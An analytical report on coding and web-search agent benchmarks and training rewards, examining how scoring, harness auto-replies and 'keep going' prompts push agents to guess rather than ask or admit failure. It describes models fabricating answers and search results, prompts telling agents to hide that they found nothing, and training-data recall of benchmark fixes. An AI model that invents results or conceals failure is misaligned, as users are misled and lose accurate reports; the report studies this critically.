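| Removed for any reason | 68.3% | 1,160 |
| Left after the screening | 31.7% | 539 |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. OpenAI included as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and picked the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take more than an hour, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

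The shares of tasks with unclear issues and with unfair tests add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of the sample. At least 31.1% of the sampled tasks must therefore have had both faults, which is about four-fifths of those with an unclear issue. This overlap makes sense because hidden tests often check for requirements that the issue leaves out.

OpenAI acknowledges that the screening probably removed too many tasks, since a single strict developer out of three could remove a task. The 38.3% is therefore a high estimate. Tasks rated 1, meaning a minor gap, stayed in, so the benchmark still rewards an agent for filling in small details sensibly.

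The screening made the measurement fairer. If an issue has two equally plausible readings and the tests accept only one, an excellent programmer with nobody to ask will fail half the time. GPT-4o's best score in an openly available harness rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of this gain came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

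The screening also removed the tasks where a question would have helped most. OpenAI screened out issues that were "underspecified and hence unfair" to test on, which is the right criterion for a test of programming skill without a user. But the issues came from real projects, whose developers could discuss what was missing, as they did in the scikit-learn case. Someone who gives a coding agent similar requests at work will probably send many that the screening would have removed. A score on the remaining tasks doesn't show whether the agent would ask about underspecified requests or guess.

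OpenAI could have kept the unclear issues and added a simulated user who knew the missing details. The benchmark would have been more expensive, and its scores would have depended partly on how well the simulated user answered. Some later tests of whether models act without checking take this approach.

### What the screening missed

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some tests reject correct solutions and that models have seen some of the tasks and their fixes in training. It also notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

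To find out, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details of the implementation that a correct solution doesn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that the issue doesn't mention.
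- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

These 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the true share of faulty tasks may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The research group Epoch AI estimated only 5 to 10%, partly because three people had already screened each task. OpenAI's audit suggests that this estimate is too low, unless the two organizations define a fault differently. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

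So the screening didn't remove every task with missing information, but the ones it missed are poor tests of whether an agent asks good questions. In one, the issue is a request for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A user who wants better diagrams won't care what an internal function is called, so a sensible agent wouldn't ask.

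Another task, from SymPy, describes one solution that the function `nthroot_mod` misses, but the tests also cover two other problems that the same pull request fixed. An agent can fix exactly what the issue describes and still score zero. The description seems complete, so a careful agent has no reason to ask whether there is more to do.

An agent can sometimes pass such tasks because its training data included the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needs a new parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. Its training had supplied a detail that would otherwise have had to come from a user. OpenAI also got Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes.

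OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a temporary replacement. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks too, including prompts that leave out requirements the hidden tests check. Developers of open-weight models were slower to drop SWE-bench Verified, which was still in DeepSeek-V4's main table but not on the Kimi K3 card in July 2026.

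### Terminal-Bench: tasks, scoring and time limits

Terminal-Bench covers more than bug fixing. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks, such as compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. Each task has an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a sample solution that proves the task is possible.

Most tasks are scored all-or-nothing. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* shows a typical script, which runs the tests and writes a 1 to a file if they all pass and a 0 if any fails. Harbor also supports partial scores, but under this script an agent that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same 0 as one that does nothing. An agent that is unsure about one detail therefore has to guess it to have any chance of scoring, because it gets no credit for finishing the rest and reporting that detail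 as unresolved.

A task from the first version shows the kind of checking that these tests do reward. The Terminal-Bench team asked an agent to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. The file gave wavelengths in nanometers instead of the usual wavenumbers, but the agent looked for the peaks where they would be in wavenumbers. It got nonsensical results, including negative peak heights, and said it was doing a sanity check, but didn't notice the problem. It could have found the mistake without asking a user by looking carefully at the data.

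Time limits can discourage even this kind of checking. Most tasks in version 1.0 had a five-minute limit, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). The team wrote the note after OpenBlock Labs gave its agent 30 minutes for every task and appeared to take first place. The team removed the score until the company resubmitted it with the correct limits, and the agent still came first.

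Developers don't always keep to benchmarks' official limits in their reports. For *GLM-5*, Zhipu allowed two hours per task in the Terminus 2 harness and removed the time limit in Claude Code, to account for the model's generation speed. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but the scores don't show what the model can do within the official limits.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that OpenAI models scored up to 29.9 points lower on version 2.1 when they ran in the Terminus 2 harness instead of Codex, and that the gap closed when the models had more time. A low score under a tight time limit can therefore mean that an agent was slow, perhaps because it spent time testing its work, rather than unable to do the task.

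### Versions 1.0 to 4.0

The release dates and task counts below come from Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, and the changes from the Terminal-Bench team's own notes.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks that the team had checked more thoroughly |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Fixes to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks; agents are told their time limit |
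| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed and 19 fixed; 8-hour limit for every task |

Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that some of the original tasks had become unreliable. One involved downloading a YouTube video, and a solution that worked one day could fail the next because YouTube kept changing its bot defenses.

With version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team adopted a rule for version numbers that helps when comparing reports. Testers must run the agents again if the first number changes, for example because an instruction has changed, but can regrade the old runs if only the second number changes. Version 2.1 predates this rule and changed some instructions, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 2.0.

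The eight-hour limit in version 4.0 nearly removes time pressure, since leading models now rarely or never reach it. An agent has plenty of time to test its work or ask a question, but the standard format still includes nobody to answer.

### Ambiguity as a defect

Zhipu's corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which "fixes some ambiguous instructions", raised GLM-5's score. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), Zhipu's work also contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes in version 2.1 of the benchmark.

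Unclear instructions were only one of the problems with the 28 faulty tasks. Nine depended on outside resources that had changed since the team built the benchmark, and eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In `query-optimize`, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

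The team was clearly right to fix that task, because an agent that followed the instructions lost the point. The request was clear, so the agent had no reason to ask about it. Across 19 agents, Buchanan and colleagues found that the fixes in version 2.1 raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking. The old faults had understated most agents' ability without giving any of them much of an advantage.

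The right way to handle a truly ambiguous instruction is less obvious. Suppose a task says "delete the old logs" without saying how old. The benchmark designer can add "older than 30 days", and the task then tests whether the agent can find and delete the right files. The designer can also keep the instruction and add a simulated user who knows the cutoff, so the task also tests whether the agent asks before deleting anything. The worst choice is to leave the instruction vague, provide no user and have the tests accept only a 30-day cutoff, because the agent then has to guess.

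Terminal-Bench's developers make the instructions clearer, which suits a benchmark where the agent works alone. For version 3.0, they had experts review each task to make sure that the instruction matched the tests and contained neither too little nor too much detail. This review makes the benchmark a better test of skill, but it also leaves fewer tasks in which a good agent would hesitate.

The team also removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals. In its notes, it doesn't explain what the models refused to do, so readers can't tell whether the refusals were right. Removing the tasks makes the skill comparison fairer but leaves less evidence about when models refuse.

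The Terminal-Bench team says that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 come from models that refuse or exceed their output limit. A report should therefore state how many tasks a model refused, so readers can separate refusals from failed attempts.

### What happens when the agent asks anyway

Models sometimes ask questions even when there is no user, so a harness needs a way to handle them. Zhipu ran GLM-5 on SWE-bench with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. According to OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness*, the harness carries out the agent's commands as usual, but when the agent sends a message instead, a short program replies in the user's place.

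In the SWE-bench example, the program tells the agent to continue with whatever approach it thinks is suitable, and adds "YOU SHOULD NEVER ASK FOR HUMAN HELP." If the agent keeps sending messages, later replies also explain how to give up. OpenHands says the program keeps the agent from getting stuck waiting for a person, which is a problem when a tester runs hundreds of tasks overnight.

The agent gets the same reply whatever it writes, so it gets no answer if it asks which of two behaviors the user wants or honestly reports that it can't reproduce the bug. Asking doesn't end the run, so the agent can still guess afterwards. With the earlier figures of a 50% chance of guessing right and a 0.05 penalty for asking, a question lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.45.

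This harness is also less neutral than one that doesn't reply, because its reply includes an explicit order not to ask again, while an unanswered question leaves the model with no instruction about what to do next. The saved conversation shows little about the model's default behavior, except for what it did before the first automatic reply.

According to GLM-5's card, Zhipu used OpenHands with "a tailored instruction prompt", but the card doesn't include the prompt or show whether the runs used this reply. The reply is an example in OpenHands' documentation, so a tester can write a different one.

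Terminus 2, the standard agent for Terminal-Bench, gives the model even less opportunity to ask questions. Harbor describes it as an agent that "will never ask for user input" and recommends it only for isolated environments. Its only tool is a terminal session where the model types commands.

Other agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, usually have a person at the keyboard who may have to approve their actions. Harbor installs most agents inside the container and runs them in "headless" mode, without an interactive user. For agents it loads from a public registry, Harbor has a permission setting that can be "allow" or "deny", neither of which involves a person judging the particular action. The documentation's example uses "allow". The documentation for that setting doesn't cover Claude Code and Codex as Harbor normally installs them, so it doesn't show how every benchmark run handles permission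 prompts.

Running without permission prompts is sensible in a disposable container, where a mistake harms nobody. But these prompts are a safeguard that the harness controls, not the model. A company that copies the benchmark's settings to a live system removes that safeguard, leaving only the model's own caution, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

Harbor may make it easier to test for that caution. Its usage statistics record whether a run includes a simulated user, which suggests it can already provide one, although its roadmap still lists tests with simulated users as future work. A tester could keep the same containers and final tests but move a detail from the instruction to the simulated user.

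### "Keep going"

Developers can also discourage questions before the run begins. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommends three standing instructions for agents:

- **Persistence:** keep going until the user's request is completely resolved, and end the turn only when sure that the problem is solved.
- **Tool use:** read the relevant files when unsure about them, and don't guess.
- **Planning:** plan before each tool call and think about the result afterwards.

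OpenAI reports that the three together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". The guide gives a separate figure only for planning, which raised the pass rate by 4%, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from persistence, meaning not handing the task back to the user.

If the two figures use the same unit and the gains are additive, persistence and tool use together account for about 16 of the 20. Persistence could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of that. The real split could fall outside this range because the instructions may affect each other. For example, a model that writes out a plan may be more likely to stop after the plan unless told to continue.

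The size of the total gain isn't clear either. The guide gives GPT-4.1's score as 55%. If that is the score with the three instructions, and "20%" means percentage points, the model started at about 35%. If "20%" means a relative increase, the model started at about 46% and gained about 9 points.

Even a precise figure for persistence wouldn't show how much the model gained by asking fewer questions. A model can end its turn early because it has a question, because it thinks it has finished, or because it has announced its next step and then failed to take it. OpenAI's full prompt for SWE-bench warns against the last of these by telling the model that if it says it will call a tool, it must do so. Preventing stops that involve no question, like many of those that Ji and colleagues saw, would raise a score without making the model less willing to ask.

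The instruction on tool use makes the model check more by telling it to look in the files instead of making up an answer. A good agent should do this with anything it can find out itself. Some of the 20% is therefore probably a reward for checking, though only for checking the code.

SWE-bench Verified is also unlikely to reveal harm from a persistence instruction. The full prompt tells the model that it already has everything it needs and should solve the problem on its own "before coming back to me". The model mostly does have what it needs on this benchmark, because the screening removed most of the unclear issues. An instruction never to hand back an unsolved task can therefore raise the score with almost no downside. In ordinary use, the same instruction could lead an agent to guess at something that only the user knows.

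The guide gives an example of GPT-4.1 responding to an unclear request under this prompt. The whole bug report is "Bug: Typerror...". The model replies that this is too vague to start debugging and lists the information it needs, such as the full error message. In the same response, it says it will search for test files and logs, and it lists the contents of the project folder.

This is a good first step, because the folder might contain the error message, and the user shouldn't have to supply something the agent can find. The example stops there, so it doesn't show what the model would do if the search found nothing. A good agent would then ask the user, but the prompt tells the model never to end its turn before solving the problem.

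OpenAI was later more open about this trade-off. Its *GPT-5 prompting guide* recommends nearly the same persistence instruction for developers who want to "reduce occurrences of clarifying questions". For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to tell coding agents when to continue and when to ask for help. That is better advice for real work because some requests are clear and others aren't.

A report that gives a score on either benchmark should publish the full prompt and any automatic replies. If the prompt or replies included an instruction not to ask questions, a low ask rate in those runs mainly shows that the model followed that instruction.

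## BrowseComp: one short answer, right or wrong

BrowseComp, a widely reported benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether an agent can find an obscure fact on the web. As in the coding benchmarks, the agent has no user to ask. It only searches, reads pages and gives one short answer, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would take a damaging action such as cancelling the wrong flight. But it does show how an agent is scored when it stops and admits it found nothing.

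### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark of searching through large collections of data, describes how OpenAI's question writers worked:

1. They started with a fact, which would be the answer.
2. They added clues until only that fact fitted all of them.
3. They tried up to five simple searches to make sure that none gave the answer away.
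4. They checked that leading models, including OpenAI's own deep research agent, failed the question.
5. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, they made the question harder.

*BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese counterpart built in the same way. One question asks for the title of a well-known television drama, given that the actress in the second female role entered show business in 1993, the female lead's current husband comes from Huzhou, and the male lead appeared on China's Spring Festival Gala "six years later". The answer is *Love of Parents*.

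The questions are hard to answer but easy to grade. Anyone who has the title can check the cast in a few minutes, but without it there is no obvious place to start, because each clue fits many people.

### What "I could not find it" scores

A language model judges each response. BrowseComp's grading prompt, which Zhou and colleagues reprint, gives the judge the question, the agent's response and the correct answer. The judge extracts the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if the response has no exact answer. It then marks the response correct if the two answers match, with a small margin for numbers, and incorrect otherwise.

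An agent that replies "I could not find it" has given no exact answer, so the judge writes "None" and marks the response incorrect. The agent scores zero, the same as one that names the wrong drama. The judge must consider only whether the agent's answer matches the correct one, so a lucky guess scores as much as an answer with good evidence.

| Question | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| Are any tasks underspecified? | Not by design |
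| Does anyone answer a question? | No |
| Is non-action ever correct? | No, every question has an answer |
| Does a wrong act score lower than no act? | No, both score zero |
| Do turns or time run out? | It depends on the harness |

The first row needs a caveat, because a question writer can't search the whole web for a second answer. Zhou and colleagues had several AI systems attempt 404 candidate questions, checked the results by hand, and removed 115 questions they found ambiguous. If some BrowseComp questions are also ambiguous, an agent can find a valid answer and still score zero, and it can't ask which answer the writer meant.

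*HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual test of the same kind, gives one example for the last row. When the agent reaches the step limit, the harness prompts it to stop using tools and "provide your best final answer now", however little it has found.

Guessing scores better than stopping on BrowseComp, so some testers write prompts that discourage stopping. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) told their agents to assume that every question has an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one. That is sensible for BrowseComp, where every question does have an answer, but a company that copied the prompt into a research assistant would be telling it to hide its failures.

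### Stated confidence

In BrowseComp, the agent also states its confidence in its answer, from 0 to 100%. This doesn't affect accuracy, the figure that model reports publish. Testers use the stated confidence to calculate calibration error, which measures how far confidence is from accuracy. They group the answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right half the time has a calibration error of 40%.

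Giving models a search tool probably makes some of them overconfident, but not necessarily all. According to Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI reported that search increased models' calibration error. Zhou and colleagues found the same for DeepSeek-R1, whose error rose from 59% to 65%. But DeepSeek's standard chat product had a lower error with search (66%) than DeepSeek-V3 had without it (72%), and OpenAI's Deep Research, the most accurate system they tested, had an error of only 9%.

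Under the grading prompt, the judge also records 100% confidence when a response states none. An agent that honestly says it found nothing but leaves out the confidence line therefore counts as both wrong and completely confident.

Ou and colleagues found that the stated confidence of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, was much too high but still informative. When stated confidence was 90 to 94%, neither model was right more than about 53% of the time. When it was below 70%, they were almost never right. Withholding all those low-confidence answers would barely lower a model's score, but it wouldn't raise it either, even though a user would much rather have no answer than one that is almost certainly wrong.

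### Persistence, and when to give up

BrowseComp mainly measures whether an agent can keep searching productively after its first ideas fail. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), people who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried. Much of an agent's advantage comes from being able to keep opening pages long after a person would have stopped.

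More persistent agents also tend to score higher. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ran 830 of the questions on a fixed collection of documents. With the same search tool, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and got 70% right, while GPT-4.1 made about 9 and got 35% right. These are different models, so the extra searches may explain only part of the gap. Better search results help too. With a weaker search tool, GPT-5 searched slightly more but got only 56% right.

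An agent taking BrowseComp should never give up, because every question has an answer and a wrong guess carries no penalty. In real use, there is often no answer to find, and a wrong guess has consequences. Suppose a buyer asks an agent when a supplier last recalled a product, and the supplier has never recalled one. The most useful reply is that the agent searched the regulators' databases and found no recall. An agent that assumes there must be an answer may instead report a recall by a company with a similar name.

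*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests what agents do when the answer is missing. It runs each question with and without the passages that contain the answer, and allows the search tool to report that it found nothing reliable. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to accept this message and decline to answer. Their made-up answers fell by 84%, and they were no less accurate on the questions that did have answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead, and Search-R1, an open model trained for search, invented search results. Search-R1's behavior suggests that training on search may discourage giving up, but one model is weak evidence. The Qwen results are more encouraging because they show that a clear message from the tool can get an open-weight model to stop.

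*LiveBrowseComp* includes a similar experiment, in which agents searched a collection without any of the documents that supported the right answer. Kimi K2.6 answered 25.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts when it had no search tool, but only 2.3% when it searched this collection. *LiveBrowseComp* treats the drop as a weakness, arguing that a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when its search finds no support. Keeping the answer would raise the score, but dropping an unsupported answer is often better for the user. The success rate doesn't show how often the model simply dropped its answer and how often it switched to a wrong one.

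A judge can give credit for stopping if its instructions allow it. Under the judge's prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), it is appropriate to stop searching and state that a question is unanswerable.

### Buying a higher score with more effort

One way to raise a BrowseComp score is to let the agent try again. Ou and colleagues compared several ways of using up to ten attempts per question:

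| Method | gpt-oss-120b (%) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8 | 29.5 |
| Most common answer from ten attempts | 47.5 | 36.7 |
| Try again only when confidence is low | 54.5 | 41.8 |
| At least one of ten attempts is right | 70.3 | 68.6 |

An agent couldn't achieve the last row's score in practice, because nobody tells it which of its ten answers is right. In the third row, the harness starts a new attempt whenever the model's confidence is below a set level, and tells the model to avoid its earlier answers. This took about four attempts per question for gpt-oss-120b and six for DeepSeek-V3.1. The method makes good use of the model's confidence estimates, but the user never sees them. If all ten attempts fall below the set level, the harness still submits the answer with the highest confidence.

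Another way is to give the agent more room to work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long search can fill the window with old results before the agent finds the answer.

DeepSeek-V3.2 has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and more than 20% of its BrowseComp runs went over that limit. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek tested several ways to free up space once the window was 80% full. Without any of them, the model scored 51.4. Summarizing the run so far and continuing from the summary raised the score to as much as 60.2, with an average of 364 steps per question. Deleting all the earlier tool calls and their results instead raised it to 67.6.

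Kimi K3 gains much less from this kind of context management because its window holds a million tokens. Moonshot AI reports 90.4 with the full window and no context management, and 91.2 when the harness condenses the history once it reaches 300,000 tokens. The difference is about ten questions out of 1,266, which could easily be chance.

Context management is a legitimate improvement that real users can benefit from too. But it makes scores from different reports hard to compare. *LiveBrowseComp* ran several open-weight models in one harness without it:

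| Model | Published score, with context management | Shared harness, without it | New questions about recent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.6 | 51.4 | 37.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9 | 60.6 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 | 75.9 | 59.0 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.4 | 61.4 | 38.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Kimi K2.5 by 8.5 points in the published scores but by only 0.8 in the shared harness. Much of the published lead may therefore come from how the developers ran the models.

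The last column gives scores on *LiveBrowseComp*'s own 335 questions, which depend on facts published in the 90 days before its team built the test. People found these questions about as hard as BrowseComp's, but models scored far lower on them. On BrowseComp, models can often recall a likely answer and use the web to confirm it.

### A test that penalizes wrong answers

Unlike BrowseComp, AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, discourages guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models must answer from memory, without tools. The instructions tell them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

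A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). Three figures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions that it doesn't get right.
- Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which takes off a point for each wrong answer.

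The index uses a penalty of λ = 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would score 0, which would place it fourth among the 36 models they tested. That model would also have a perfect hallucination rate of 0%, so readers need to see accuracy as well.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Kimi K3 in July, its accuracy was 46%, up from 33% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Its hallucination rate also rose, from 39% to 51%, and its index went from 6 to 18. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* interprets this as the model fabricating more answers even as it gets more questions right. That is true, but the increase is tiny. The two rates imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

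| | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 46 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 28 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 41 | 26 |

Leaving out partially correct answers, about 37% of the answers Kimi K3 gave were wrong, compared with 44% for Kimi K2.6, so a user has more reason to trust an answer from Kimi K3. Kimi K3's hallucination rate of 51% is not the share of its answers that were wrong.

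The higher hallucination rate shows that when Kimi K3 fails to give the right answer, it is more likely than Kimi K2.6 to give a wrong one instead of leaving the question unanswered. But the rate can rise without any extra wrong answers, so it doesn't show that Kimi K3 is more prone to wrong guesses on the same questions. If Kimi K3 had correctly answered 13 of the questions that Kimi K2.6 left unanswered, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have risen from 39% to about 48%. Only a question-by-question comparison could show how much of the actual rise came from new guesses.

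These figures also can't show whether work on BrowseComp made Kimi K3 guess more. The previous update is evidence that a model's BrowseComp score can rise without more guessing. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 65% for Kimi K2.5 to 39% for Kimi K2.6. The BrowseComp score in *LiveBrowseComp*'s shared harness rose slightly, from 60.6 to 62.4. Moonshot AI had made the model much more willing to leave a question unanswered, even though BrowseComp gives no credit for doing so.

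## Following the benchmark into the training

A benchmark's scoring rules affect a model only if its developer trains it on similar tasks with similar rewards, or uses the score to choose between training methods or candidate models. As the example of Kimi K2.6 suggests, a reader can't infer what a model has learned from those rules alone.

Some reports show that developers used benchmark scores to make training choices, though such evidence is scarce. In *GLM-4.5*, Zhipu compares sets of training questions by how much each improves a small experimental model on GPQA-Diamond, a published science test. A benchmark can influence training this way even if none of its tasks are in the training data. Training tasks and rewards are easier to find because most reports have a section on post-training.

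### What to look for

Three questions cover most of what a reader needs from that section:

1. Do the training tasks resemble the headline benchmarks? A GitHub issue with hidden tests has the same format as SWE-bench Verified, and an obscure question with one short answer has the same format as BrowseComp.
2. Is there a simulated user, and at which stage? In the example runs that a model imitates, a simulated user shows the model what a conversation looks like. In reinforcement learning, a simulated user gives the model's own questions a chance to earn reward.
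3. What earns reward? An outcome reward pays only for the result, while a rubric (a list of criteria that a judge applies) can also pay for how the agent behaved along the way.

Here are the answers for three reports from 2025:

| Report | Training tasks that resemble headline benchmarks | Simulated user | What earns reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | GitHub issues with tests; invented tool tasks, for imitation only | In the runs to imitate | Passing tests; for open-ended requests, the model's own judgment |
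| *GLM-4.5* | GitHub issues with tests; obscure web questions; function calls; customer conversations | In the runs to imitate and in reinforcement learning | Passing tests, right answers, matching calls and completed tasks |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | GitHub issues with tests; obscure web questions | None described | Automatic checks, with a penalty for length; rubrics for some searches |

### Eight attempts at one task

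All three developers use reinforcement learning that compares a model's attempts at the same task. It subtracts the average reward across those attempts from each attempt's reward, then makes the steps in that attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a developer uses the request from the customer with two bookings as a training task. The answer key requires cancelling one particular booking, and the model makes eight attempts. It asks which booking the customer means in two attempts and guesses in the other six, three times correctly. If nobody answers the questions, three of the eight attempts succeed, so the average reward is 0.375. If a simulated customer answers and the model then cancels the right booking, five succeed and the average is 0.625.

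| | Attempts | Reward minus average, nobody answers | Reward minus average, customer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 2 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| Guesses right | 3 | +0.625 | +0.375 |
| Guesses wrong | 3 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| Average of the six guesses | | +0.125 | −0.125 |

When nobody answers, asking gets the same result as cancelling the wrong booking. Guessing averages +0.125, so training makes the model guess more, even though half of its guesses are wrong. When the customer answers, the signs reverse and training favors asking.

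The same calculation works for other numbers. Let f be the share of attempts that ask, A the success rate of those attempts and G the success rate of guessing. After subtracting the group's average, the two averages are:

asking: (1 − f)(A − G)

guessing: −f(A − G)

Training therefore favors whichever approach succeeds more often, which may not be asking, even with a simulated user. If the user's answers are so unhelpful that asking also succeeds only half the time, A equals G and training favors neither.

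Adding a simulated user late won't teach a model to ask questions if it never asks any, because f is then 0 and reinforcement learning has no successful questions to reinforce. The model first needs to ask at least occasionally, which it can learn by imitating example runs that contain questions.

A model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same reward. *GLM-4.5* says this of tasks that are too easy or too hard, and it is also true of ambiguous ones. If a missing detail is impossible to guess and nobody answers the model's question, all eight attempts score zero, so training doesn't discourage asking. Training discourages asking on tasks where a guess sometimes works.

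*Kimi K2* gives a formula that shows how strong the push can be. For each attempt, training aims for

new probability / old probability = exp((r − m)/τ),

where r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average and τ is a constant that limits how far the model moves in one step (it has nothing to do with τ-bench). If τ were 1, the formula would aim to make each right guess 1.87 times as likely and each unanswered question 0.69 times as likely. Training can't hit all these targets exactly, because the probabilities of all possible attempts have to add up to 1.

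Training on one such task would barely change a model, and the effect on its behavior in other tasks is harder to predict. Most training tasks have fairly complete instructions, so the model is right not to ask about them. The model might learn to ask only when something important is missing, or it might learn not to ask at all. Which happens can't be determined from the arithmetic and has to be tested.

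### Kimi K2: invented tools and a model that judges itself

Moonshot AI writes in *Kimi K2* that ACEBench's method of generating data inspired the one it used for training data, and ACEBench is the second score in the abstract. The developers therefore had the benchmark's kind of task in mind when they designed the data, though this doesn't mean that they trained on the test questions.

Kimi K2's developers collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and used language models to generate over 20,000 more, for uses such as financial trading and controlling robots. They then created thousands of agents with different sets of tools, and tasks for each agent. Language models simulated users with various personalities, and a separate simulator produced the tools' responses, sometimes including errors or partial failures. A judge compared each run with a rubric written for the task, and the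 developers trained Kimi K2 to imitate only the runs that met the criteria.

Because these users can reply, a run in which the agent asks a good question can pass. Each rubric also lists the expected pattern of tool use, so it could require the agent to confirm a purchase with the user before making it. The report doesn't include the rubrics, so readers can't tell how often they required a step like that.

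The simulated users appear in the imitation stage. For software tasks in reinforcement learning, the report describes GitHub issues with executable tests. This matches the left-hand case in the table of eight attempts, unless the harness also provided someone the model could ask.

Open-ended requests such as creative writing have no automatic check, so Kimi K2 judges its own responses by comparing them in pairs against several sets of criteria. One criterion favors follow-up questions if the model uses them "judiciously". Under another, the response should give a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. A judge could use the first criterion to prefer "Which booking do you mean?" and the second to prefer a response that picks one.

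In an appendix, Moonshot acknowledges that these criteria may favor responses that "appear confident and assertive" even when a request is ambiguous. It gives two reasons. The rules discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and they reward direct answers to requests for a recommendation or an explanation. As a result, the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. (The two rules printed just before this passage ban only opening compliments and sentences that praise the response itself. The ban on disclaimers must come from a rule that isn't printed, or from how the judge applies these two.)

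This is unusually direct evidence that a training reward can favor confidence over caution. However, it concerns the wording of replies, and an agent can write confidently and still ask before it cancels anything. Moonshot doesn't report that the reward made Kimi K2 more likely to act on a guess.

In training Kimi K2, Moonshot also used a reward model trained to find factual claims that nothing in the conversation supports. This should discourage an agent from inventing a booking number, but it is less likely to stop the agent from choosing between two real bookings, since a choice isn't a factual claim.

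### GLM-4.5: a user for some tasks but not others

*GLM-4.5* describes training tasks that resemble four of the five benchmark families in this report. For web search, Zhipu built questions that require facts from several pages, partly by having people obscure details from those pages. The reward for a search run depends only on whether its final answer is right, as on BrowseComp. For coding, the reward comes mainly from tests attached to real GitHub issues, as on SWE-bench Verified.

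In one of the two ways Zhipu trained function calling, the model sees the conversation so far and writes the next step. It gets a reward of 1 only if its function call matches the expected call exactly, including every argument. If the expected step is a call and the model asks a question instead, it gets 0. The report says the next step can also be a reply to the user, but its reward formula covers only calls, so it isn't clear how Zhipu scored appropriate questions.

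In the other method, the model works through a whole task and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds. Some of these tasks include a simulated user whom the model must talk to "to obtain complete task information". In these tasks a good question can earn reward, as in the right-hand column of the table. Zhipu deserves credit for this, because the search and coding tasks lack it.

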